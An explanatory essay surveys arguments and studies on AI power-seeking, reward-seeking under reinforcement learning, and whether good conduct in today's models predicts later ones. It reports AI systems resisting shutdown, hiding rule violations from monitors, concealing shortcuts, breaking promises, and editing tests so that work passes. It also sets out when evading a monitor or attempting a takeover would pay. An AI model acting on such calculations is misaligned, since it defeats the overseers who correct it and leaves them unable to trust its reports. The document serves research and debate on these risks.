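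He lists five of these. An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, so it has a reason to keep operating. It has a reason to protect its final goals from change, as Dung and Häggström argued. It also has reasons to improve its own reasoning, develop better technology and acquire resources.

None of this requires a fear of death, and a program that can copy itself may have no reason to avoid losing one copy if another carries on with the same goal. Whether an agent has a reason to protect its goals is more controversial. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Someone who has just given up collecting stamps, for example, isn't neglecting the means to any goal they still have.

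Bostrom argues that a machine could have reason to acquire vast resources even without the desire for status that often drives people to pursue wealth far beyond their needs. He reasons that advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backup copies and defences. Acquiring more would also take little effort, because a single space probe that could build copies of itself could eventually reach much of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to protect that planet and plan how to use it.

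A small goal may not stop a machine from acquiring more and more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again, inspect them and build better instruments to check them. Each check makes the agent only slightly more certain that it has succeeded, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it will keep acquiring resources for more checks.

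The thesis also has limits. An agent without easy ways to gather or use resources may find expansion a waste of effort. Rivals of similar strength may already have taken what is available, and Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how the possibility of powerful rivals would change an agent's reasoning. Greater intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses, either. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

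### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, such as rooms in a building, and each state gives it a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the optimal policy earns the most reward over time. The agent may discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) for every step it waits.

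They define the power of a state *s* as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible sets of rewards:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the largest discounted total reward the agent can earn from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent can't influence it. The fraction at the front keeps the result from growing without limit when the agent is very patient.

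Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

According to the theorems, "most" reward functions favour keeping options open, where "most" means a majority of the ways to assign a given set of rewards. For example, a robot might have to end up permanently switched off, in a library or in a garden, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 assigned to those states in any order. Two of the six possible assignments give "off" the 3, and the robot would then choose to be off. In the other four, it would avoid shutdown. With 99 places to go besides "off", it would avoid shutdown in 99 per cent of the possible assignments.

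Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. In environments with certain symmetries, one set of possibilities contains a copy of another, as a building with three rooms contains a copy of a building with two. Whatever rewards we start with, at least as many ways of shuffling them favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring. They also found a small environment where the action that led to more power was best only a third of the time, so the result isn't true by definition.

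The proof assumes that the agent always acts optimally, that the environment is finite and that the agent can see its full state. It also counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, even those that training is unlikely to produce. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

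*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops two of these assumptions, that the environment is finite and that the agent acts optimally. It extends the argument to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. A decision-maker is "retargetable" if people can redirect it towards different outcomes by changing some setting, such as its goal. The extension answers the objection that no real system acts optimally, but it doesn't show which goals training will produce.

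### From useful power to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. The example shows that an agent doesn't always pursue what would be useful to it, but it gives no reason to expect the same restraint from a machine that has only one goal and none of these values.

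Thorstad also argues that the theorems support less than they appear to. They define power only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, so an agent that resists shutdown might be trying to benefit humanity or save the whales.

His most inventive objection replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it might do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most reward functions favour going there. We could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. A sensible agent would presumably regard all those states as much the same. But if adding thousands of states doesn't change what the agent does, we can't predict how likely it is to resist shutdown by counting states.

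Thorstad's remaining objection is that the number of shuffles that lead to a result doesn't show how likely that result is. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and if more crimes were added to the list, most shuffles would make him a criminal. But his upbringing and capacity for moral learning make those shuffled values very unlikely.

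Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but say it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. So the disagreement is about how well training works, and counting reward functions can't settle that.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis by supposing that an agent's desires are random. Such an agent might want to put the Nike symbol on the face of the moon, to use an example from an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*. Gallow finds that instrumental rationality would still bias the agent towards leaving less to chance and preserving its desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but that removing humanity might not do this, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with. Gallow thinks we can't show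 that an agent would seek power in any worrying sense without assuming more about what it wants.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives a partial reply. Tarsney agrees that we often can't say which option offers more power without knowing the agent's goals. Whether a port or a drug patent is more useful, for instance, depends on what its owner wants. But he finds that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power would include control of both the port and the patent, so it would be useful for nearly any goal.

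### When honesty pays

Until an agent has that kind of power, it has to live among others who can reward or punish it. If a paperclip maximiser about as capable as a person steals steel, the police may catch it and a court may have it switched off, and then it makes no more paperclips. If the law lets it own property and sign contracts, it can earn money and buy steel instead. Some writers conclude that a carefully chosen set of legal rights would give most AI systems good reason to cooperate, even if their goals had nothing to do with human welfare. The exceptions would be agents that wanted to steal or do harm for its own sake.

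Repeated dealings strengthen this argument. Suppose an AI supplier earns 10 units from each month of honest trade, but could keep a customer's deposit of 100 and disappear. If δ (delta) is the probability that the business continues for another month, honest trade earns on average

10 / (1 − δ)

which is more than 100 when δ is above 0.9. Reputation makes honesty pay even at lower values, because a cheated customer warns others. But if the supplier knows that this month is its last, honest trade earns 10 and theft earns 100. Gemini 3 Pro's defection in the last round of Affonso's games fits this pattern.

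The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that war between rational opponents results from a failure to bargain, because both sides lose something by fighting and some settlement would leave both better off than war. Suppose two sides dispute 100 units, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever wins. Each can expect an average of 40 units from war, so any division that gives both more than 40 is better for both.

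This reasoning protects the weaker side much less when power is very unequal. Suppose two sides are disputing 100 units, one would win a war 99 per cent of the time, and each would lose only 1 unit by fighting. The stronger side can then expect 98 units from a war and the weaker side nothing. Both would still do better with a peaceful settlement, but the weaker side could get at most 2 units from it. Such a deal is close to extortion, and the weaker side's terms get worse as the stronger side grows.

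Secret crimes are another weak point, since nobody can bargain over a threat they don't know about. Suppose an AI could double its wealth from 1 to 2 by harming its human business partners, with a 40 per cent chance that someone catches it and takes everything. The maximiser in the table above would go ahead, because 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 is more than 1. The cautious agent would refuse, because 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 is less than 0.5. Better policing would deter the maximiser too if it raised the chance of getting caught above 50 per cent.

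People disagree about how much human honesty depends on calculating whether cheating will succeed. Sceptics of AI rights think most people want so badly to fit in that they rarely look for ways to cheat, and that machines may lack this motive. Supporters think people are honest mainly because cheating usually fails, and that rational machines would learn the same lesson. They cite the spread of cheating in schools after ChatGPT made it easy. If supporters are right, good behaviour will last only as long as institutions make cheating unprofitable, and those institutions would have to keep up with increasingly clever machines.

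Trade also stops protecting people who no longer have much to sell. *But why would the AI kill us?* observes that horses are still around after losing their economic use because some people care about them. Optimists reply that a group with little influence is rarely worth attacking, just as hunter-gatherers rarely stand in the way of a modern person's plans. But people destroy the habitats of wild animals without seeing them as rivals. Unlike animals, people could negotiate. AI systems that expect stronger successors might also support a rule protecting the weak, because they may need it themselves one day, but only if they expect their successors to keep it.

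Bostrom warned in 2012 that a machine may cooperate with people only while doing so serves its goal. An agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi may treat people well as long as this brings it more digits. If it ever expects to get more digits by destroying humanity, it will change its behaviour at once, even though its goal is the same.

### Goals that make rebellion a bad bet

Another approach is to make AI systems more like the cautious agent by shaping how much they value great wealth. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training them to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would choose a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. This would provide a second line of defence if training gave a system the wrong goals, because people could then pay it not to rebel.

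A maximiser with a 50 per cent chance of seizing the universe would be very expensive to pay off, since it would want more than half the universe. Forethought's researchers compare this with an AI whose utility from wealth *w*, in dollars, is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

The AI's utility can't exceed 1, so an even chance of getting the universe is worth at most 0.5 to it. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people would keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars, and that it would otherwise get nothing. If *u*(*x*) is the utility of *x* dollars, the promise is worth 0.51 × *u*(*x*), which passes 0.5 when *x* is about 394. If the AI discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

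The researchers chose this formula partly because an AI that followed it would be just as cautious however rich it got. The cautious agent in the table becomes less cautious as it gets richer. It refuses an even chance of losing 1 unit or gaining 2 when it has 1 unit, but accepts the same bet when it has 10.

Developers wouldn't have to get the AI's level of risk aversion exactly right. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse than intended would want about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a bargain for superintelligent work. But an AI that was too risk-averse might steal $10 if it was almost sure to succeed, instead of waiting for a larger but less certain wage. A risk-averse AI could still take risks with its employer's money. Hedge funds already design bonuses so that traders who are careful with their own wealth will take bigger risks with the fund's.

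The plan fails if the AI is more confident of taking over than of getting paid. An AI that thinks it has a 99.9 per cent chance of a successful takeover and a 99 per cent chance of being paid would rebel whatever the offer. Forethought's researchers therefore hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal their bad goals or help make their successors safe. They concede that an AI with no interest in resources might be even better, but they expect training one to be very hard, since many training tasks reward acquiring resources.

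One reader objected that cautious AIs would give no warning, because they would rebel only once strong enough to win. Forethought replied that an AI that accepted payment for proving it had bad goals would provide a warning without the damage of a rebellion. That depends on the AI believing the offer, but people who test AI systems often make offers they don't intend to keep.

It is also unclear whether this kind of caution would survive enormous stakes. Developers can realistically train a model only on small gambles, while a takeover would be the largest gamble possible. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* makes a small model, Qwen3-8B, risk-averse at low stakes and then tests it at astronomically high ones. In a discussion of *Risk averse AIs*, one commenter said they would be surprised if risk aversion carried over to superintelligence with anything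 like current techniques. The reply was that nobody can be sure, but the chance is good enough to justify trying.

### Does great ability require ruthlessness?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is much more pessimistic. In his February 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he asks how a machine could run innovative companies for years or invent whole new sciences. Random actions would never achieve this, so the machine must have some way of finding the right ones. Byrnes thinks only two ways work in practice. Either the machine imitates skilled people, or it has goals and searches for whatever actions will achieve them.

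He thinks an AI that searches for whatever actions get results will be ruthless unless its designers find a way to prevent it. If its goal is to make a person happy, it may drug them by force. If it is given a rule against lying, it will try to avoid getting caught rather than to be honest.

Byrnes doesn't regard current language models as ruthless, because he thinks they get almost all their ability from imitating people. But he doubts that imitation can take a machine far beyond human knowledge. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years. To develop new sciences, as humanity has since the Stone Age, they would need a way to decide which ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that the only way is to judge ideas by their results, and that selecting for results would gradually remove the decency the models had learned from human writing.

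Several readers disagreed, including one who expected developers to keep training a model's character while it learned, and thought this would more likely than not produce good-natured AIs. The same reader doubted that imitation and the pursuit of results were the only two explanations, since people also learn from surprises. Byrnes answered that a machine that learned for centuries without human help would need a fixed objective to stop its errors from piling up, and that this objective would come to dominate everything else.

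Another reader pointed out that developers are already relying more on reinforcement learning, which rewards results. If Byrnes is right, models should become more ruthless as this training contributes more of their ability. The evidence so far is mixed. Some reasoning models free-ride in economic games, but extended thinking barely reduced cooperation in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The same critic raised the example of human inventors. People pursue results over many years and have created language, science and industry, but most aren't ruthless, because they also have social instincts. Byrnes agrees that evolution gave people these instincts and that programmers might one day give machines something similar, but he says nobody has worked out how.

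## Can good behaviour in today's models be expected of later ones?

Neither the ruthless AIs that Byrnes fears nor the wise ones that Adelstein would put in charge exist yet, so the closest evidence about either is how present models behave. Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, thinks AIs are already nicer than people and that this is "only likely to improve over time".

A good record is weaker evidence here than it would be for a person, because a later model is a different system. The optimist is like an employer who hires a school's next graduate because the last one was honest. That is reasonable under three conditions:

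1. **Similar training.** The school still teaches what it taught before.
2. **Similar situations.** The new job offers no temptations that the old one lacked.
3. **Settled motives.** The last graduate cared about honesty and wasn't just behaving well while the manager watched.

If one of these fails, later models may still behave well, but the record gives us less reason to expect it. Behaviour can change quickly, even from one version to the next. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected cartels, which few people could have predicted from Opus 5's record in the vending-machine contests.

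### More training on tasks that a computer scores

Tom Davidson, whose note for Forethought argued that training makes models kind, doubts that the first condition will hold. Developers are running out of internet text, so he expects future agents to be trained much more on automatically scored games, programming and AI research. This scoring rewards whatever makes an agent productive, and he says it might instil drives such as making progress minute by minute, avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require, and disliking a clock that shows the project running late.

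None of these drives is greedy, and Davidson doesn't particularly expect selfish ones unless a faulty score rewards them. He worries more about indifference. A system that cared mainly about finishing projects might waste much of the future on things of no value to people, though he still expects the rest of its training to leave it with some kindness.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) frames the problem as how often an action earns reward in each situation. Suppose an agent can finish a job only by deleting a colleague's files. A human supervisor would usually reward finishing the job, but not in this case. A program that checks only whether the job is done rewards finishing every time, so the agent gets no signal about when to stop.

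Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that more training can make an agent less safe even when a monitor punishes violations. In an invented example, finishing a task earns 1 point, and the agent finishes 30 per cent of the time if it obeys the safety rules and every time if it breaks them. A monitor catches a violation with probability *q* and deducts 2 points. Obeying the rules then earns 0.3 on average and breaking them earns 1 − 2*q*, so breaking them earns more whenever *q* is below 0.35. If the monitor catches half of the violations, breaking the rules earns 0 on average and the agent does better by obeying. But if the agent learns to hide its violations and the monitor catches only a quarter of them, breaking the rules earns 0.5, which is more than obeying earns.

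Baum uses this analysis to explain the Hugging Face incident, in which a model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack despite safety instructions it appeared to understand. In Baum's view, the model had learned to treat the rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what its developers wanted.

Experiments support the general worry. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games, each with a hidden loophole, such as a score the model could tamper with or a task it graded itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists similar conduct in current systems, such as writing programs that recognise the test cases instead of solving the problem, or playing down faults in their work.

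As a remedy, Davidson suggests that a programming agent could train in a virtual company, where developers could occasionally grade how it treated colleagues and customers as well as whether its code worked. He also expects training in kindness to vary by job. An AI counsellor would get plenty, while an AI that plans deliveries might get very little, so a later model's behaviour in conversation may be weak evidence of how related models behave in a warehouse.

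### Does training teach models to please the grader?

If automatic scoring produces reward-seeking, ordinary tests may not reveal it. A model that wants to serve its users and a model that wants a high score do exactly the same thing whenever the grader rewards good service. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them by changing what a model believes its grader wants. They proceeded in four steps:

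1. They chose pairs of programming styles with no right answer, such as putting text in single or double quotation marks.
2. They generated thousands of false documents, including memos, news articles and training manuals. In this fictional world, the grader rewards one style and another party, such as the users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the other.
3. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
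4. They gave both copies programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style.

Suppose a model uses single quotation marks in 80 per cent of its answers when it believes the grader likes them and the users don't, and in 30 per cent when it believes the reverse. The 50-point gap measures how much the model favours the grader's preference over the users'. The documents never depicted an AI following anyone's preference, so the model had no examples of this behaviour to copy.

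The researchers used training documents to tell models about a grader's preferences because a model that reads about them in its instructions may suspect that it is being tested. They set two parties against each other because, in early trials with only one party, models assumed that everyone else wanted the same thing.

Researchers used the method to compare four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive points in one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their tendency to side with one of those other parties over another changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other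 two.

Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
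| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it thought would earn reward. When it believed that honesty would, it kept its promise more often than the early version did. In one transcript that the researchers picked out, the late version wrote "This is explicit deception" just before breaking its promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, produced a similar pattern.

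To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, each to please a known party. On the simplest tasks, the measurements identified the right party for all three. On the other tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers also measured two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on programming tasks. Cheating raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

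The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the versions tested had none of the safety training that models receive before release. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The reason may be that Olmo 3 had too little reinforcement learning, or a different kind. Reinforcement learning can apparently increase reward-seeking, but it doesn't do so in every model.

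### Why such traits might spread

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research ask why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Their framework measures the separate pressures that training puts on a trait. It predicts that more varied training with the same total computing power favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

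A simplified example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model can earn reward either by a trick that works in only one kind of task or by working out what the grader rewards, which works in all of them. At first it uses the right trick for the task in 10 per cent of attempts and reasons about the grader in 0.1 per cent, so the approaches start with weights of 0.1 and 0.001. Training lasts 100 rounds, and each round in which an approach earns reward multiplies its weight by 1.1.

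| Kinds of task | Rounds on each | Final weight of each trick | Final weight of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,378 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 50 | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.26 | 13.8 |

With one kind of task, the trick stays 100 times as strong as reward-seeking. With ten kinds, each trick is practised in only ten rounds, while reward-seeking is practised in all 100 and ends up about 50 times as strong. *Physics of RL* reports a similar result from a more careful toy model. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start.

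The example assumes that reasoning about graders carries over from one task to the next and has no drawbacks. It also leaves out sincerely trying to do what the user wants, which works in most tasks too, so by the same arithmetic training would strengthen it as well. If sincere effort starts with ten times the weight of reward-seeking and both always earn reward, it keeps that lead. But if flawed scoring rewards reward-seeking in every round and sincere effort in only 95 of every 100, reward-seeking catches up after about 480 rounds. The outcome depends on where the model starts, how accurate the scoring is and how long training lasts.

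Developers can influence a model's starting point for reinforcement learning. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, illustrates how early advantages can grow as "the rich get richer". A model that starts with a strong habit of honesty might therefore keep it, provided that training continues to reward honesty.

Measurements from real training give this idea some support. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the behaviour of a model called Beam before and after reinforcement learning, and reports that the earlier behaviour helped to predict the later. But the frequency of a behaviour could change dramatically during training. Combining a behaviour's initial frequency with how much the scoring favoured it gave better predictions, as it might for a biologist predicting the spread of a gene.

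They also used a simple equation for how fast the average reward *R* rises:

d*R*/d*t* = *k* × σ

Here σ is the spread in reward among the model's attempts at the same task, and *k* is a constant for the training method. If every attempt scores the same, training cannot favour one over another, and the score stops rising. With *k* estimated from a single run, predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.79 across 318 runs. Developers can therefore forecast some effects of training in advance, which gives them a better basis for expecting good conduct than the last model's record alone. However, these forecasts covered the developers' own scores, and a model can improve its score for honesty without caring about honesty.

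### Good conduct when the model may know it is a test

The second condition, similar situations, fails almost by definition for the systems that people worry about most. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. A model that handles an office's petty cash has no chance to take control of a country's payment system, so its restraint with petty cash is weak evidence of how a model would behave if it had that chance. Developers can't safely test this by giving a model a real opportunity, and it may recognise a fake one.

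Models are getting better at recognising when they are being evaluated. According to OpenAI's November 2026 system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than its predecessor did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Some models also draw conclusions about the grader without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

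Recognising a test is not misconduct, and a well-motivated model would pass either way, but a pass is weaker evidence of good motives when models often recognise the test. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it, and that such a model would fail any test it didn't recognise. A pass lowers that chance to about 2 per cent if models recognise the test 10 per cent of the time, but only to about 18 per cent if they recognise it 90 per cent of the time.

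Reading a model's reasoning helps only while the model writes down what it is doing, and training can undermine this. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts it discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Counting only the open admissions would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

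Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, warned that the tools for detecting badly motivated AI are getting worse. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, meaning deceiving people in pursuit of their own goals. By May, the organisation had already changed its priorities, putting the study of how training produces such motives ahead of testing finished models. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explained that tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

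### When one habit spreads to others

Nobody can test a model in every situation, so we have to rely on its good conduct in some situations carrying over to the rest. Bad conduct can carry over in this way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. It gave such malicious answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

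Whether the model became malicious elsewhere seems to have depended on the purpose of the flawed code. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class, the model learned to write the same code without becoming malicious elsewhere. One explanation is that a model learns both the act and what kind of character would do it.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that learning to cheat on programming tasks could spread in a similar way, leading to deception and sabotage. One remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it doesn't learn to associate cheating with being bad. Højmark and colleagues note that this helps only partly, citing Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common remedies can hide the wider misconduct until something in the prompt triggers it. A developer might therefore test a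 repaired model, find nothing wrong and release it with the fault still there.

It is hard to predict how training a model on one trait will affect its other traits. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a project in which researchers trained models to have more or less of each of 24 traits and measured the effect on all 24. They then invited outsiders to predict the results. A score of 0 meant no better than chance, and noise in the data limited the best possible score to 0.85. The top entry scored 0.36, or 0.28 if the predictions it had left blank counted as forecasts of no effect. Under that stricter rule, a theory based on human psychology came first with 0.30. Traits in models are apparently related somewhat as they are in people, but not closely enough to infer one virtue from another.

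Good traits can spread too. OpenAI trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. In one scenario, a director wants brighter lights on a fleet of 620 warehouse robots for a visit in 50 minutes, while most are working. The sample answer advises against updating the whole fleet for appearances. If an update is unavoidable, the answer suggests trying it first on a few robots that are charging, with a way to undo it.

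This training improved results on several broader tests of good conduct. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main findings on the small open model GPT-OSS-20B with their own scenarios. The model improved in subjects it hadn't been trained on, and it behaved better when prompts told it to play a malicious character. The effects were much weaker in the other models they tried. They suspect their training material wasn't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

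These results are the best evidence that developers can train for general good character rather than one good habit at a time. They don't show whether the character is sincere, because a model that had only got better at guessing what graders like would also do well on new tests. Researchers could check by giving the trained models false beliefs about their graders, as Højmark and colleagues did, and seeing whether the models still behave well.

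### Training for character

Developers have started to aim at character more directly. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how it wants Claude to think and behave, explains the reasons for its principles and mostly favours good judgement over fixed rules. Adelstein approves of how it discusses ethics. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI said it did this because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It is also exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

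If this works, it would address the third condition, since a model that understood and shared the reasons for a rule would have less cause to drop it when unobserved. But a published document only states what developers want, and training still has to produce it. A reward-seeking model could learn the reasons perfectly and recite them only because graders reward doing so.

Newer models have clearly improved on some tests, including Anthropic's blackmail scenario and OpenAI's test for overstepping permission. Google found that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit this, although in rare cases it had tried to game its grading during training.

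Progress is uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's programming tool substantially reduced these omissions. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that the evaluator METR had tested with the same setup. The trend therefore depends on which kind of conduct we track, and developers have most reason to work on faults that tests already detect.

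### What evidence would justify trust?

Adelstein's essay sets six preconditions for handing major decisions to AI. The table compares them with what researchers can measure today.

| Precondition | What Adelstein asks for | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence that the AI has no hidden schemes | Conduct in tests, and a few internal signs such as awareness of graders |
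| Philosophical aptitude | Real interest in moral truth, and skill at finding it | Quality of arguments, but not whether the interest is real |
| No lock-in | Willingness to revise its values for good reasons | Whether its answers change after good arguments and not after bad ones |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Consistency across wordings, situations and time |
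| Intelligence | Enough ability for the decisions it would make | Success at tasks with results that people can check |
| Testing | Good decisions at low stakes, such as running a company | Results and conduct in simulations and small real businesses |

Coherence is the easiest to measure, and Adelstein says current models lack it. Intelligence is much easier to measure in a proof or a program than in a decision about population or space settlement, where results may take centuries to appear and people disagree about what counts as success. For philosophical aptitude, Adelstein suggests benchmarks and surveys that ask professional philosophers whether AIs are better than the best humans. Philosophers can judge an AI's argument, but they can't tell from it whether the AI would act on the conclusion.

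Alignment is the hardest result to establish, and the others depend on it. A reward-seeking AI could impress the philosophers, give consistent answers and run a company honestly as long as it expected someone to grade the results. As evidence of alignment, Adelstein would accept either consistently friendly conduct in important situations where the AI could misbehave, or research that reveals its motives from the inside. Evidence from conduct is subject to the problem of dangerous inputs. Research into motives is still incomplete, since researchers can detect that a model is thinking about a grader but can't yet identify all of its motives.

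Two of the preconditions are also in tension. Alignment tests examine the values an AI has at the time of testing, but an AI that meets the no lock-in condition may later change them. Adelstein wants it to do so only for good reasons, so people would have to test how it revises its values as well as what they are. They would also need to keep testing after it had power, when correcting it might be much harder.

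Low-stakes testing is possible now, but it can't rule out rare misconduct. If a model goes through 1,000 independent trials without misconduct, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate of misconduct in such situations is below about 0.3 per cent. A system that makes a million similar decisions a day could still misbehave up to 3,000 times a day. If a single decision could cause an irreversible catastrophe, even a far lower rate might be too high.

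More trials of the same kind would lower the limit but wouldn't answer the doubt about motives. To help answer it, researchers would need results that a reward-seeker would find hard to fake. For example, a model might keep its promises whatever it believed about its grader, or behave the same way on real work it had no reason to think anyone would check. Evidence from inside the model would provide further support if it matched the model's behaviour.

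Trusting models that don't exist yet also requires evidence about the training that will produce them. Before training a new model, developers could publish forecasts of how often it will lie, cheat or overstep its permission, and let outsiders check the results. The Beam developers' predictions are a small step towards this. If such forecasts came true over several generations of models, including after large changes in training, people would have a reason to rely on the next forecast. A single surprise, such as a fault that ordinary tests missed, would be a reason to delay giving the next model more power.

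## What would follow if machines did have these virtues?

If a future AI system reasoned better than any government and wanted nothing for itself, anyone who asked it for advice would benefit. It would take a further argument to show that it should govern. In autumn 2026, people in the AI industry began to quarrel in public about whether such a system should govern.

### Who said what in autumn 2026

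In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the driving force behind society. Ball despises this consensus. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

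Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said earlier that month that if curing cancer means losing all control over the future, that is "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

Neither of them named Anthropic, but on 25 November Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. Mills relied on unnamed people who knew of internal discussions, and the report did not present the view as company policy. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control,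 and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

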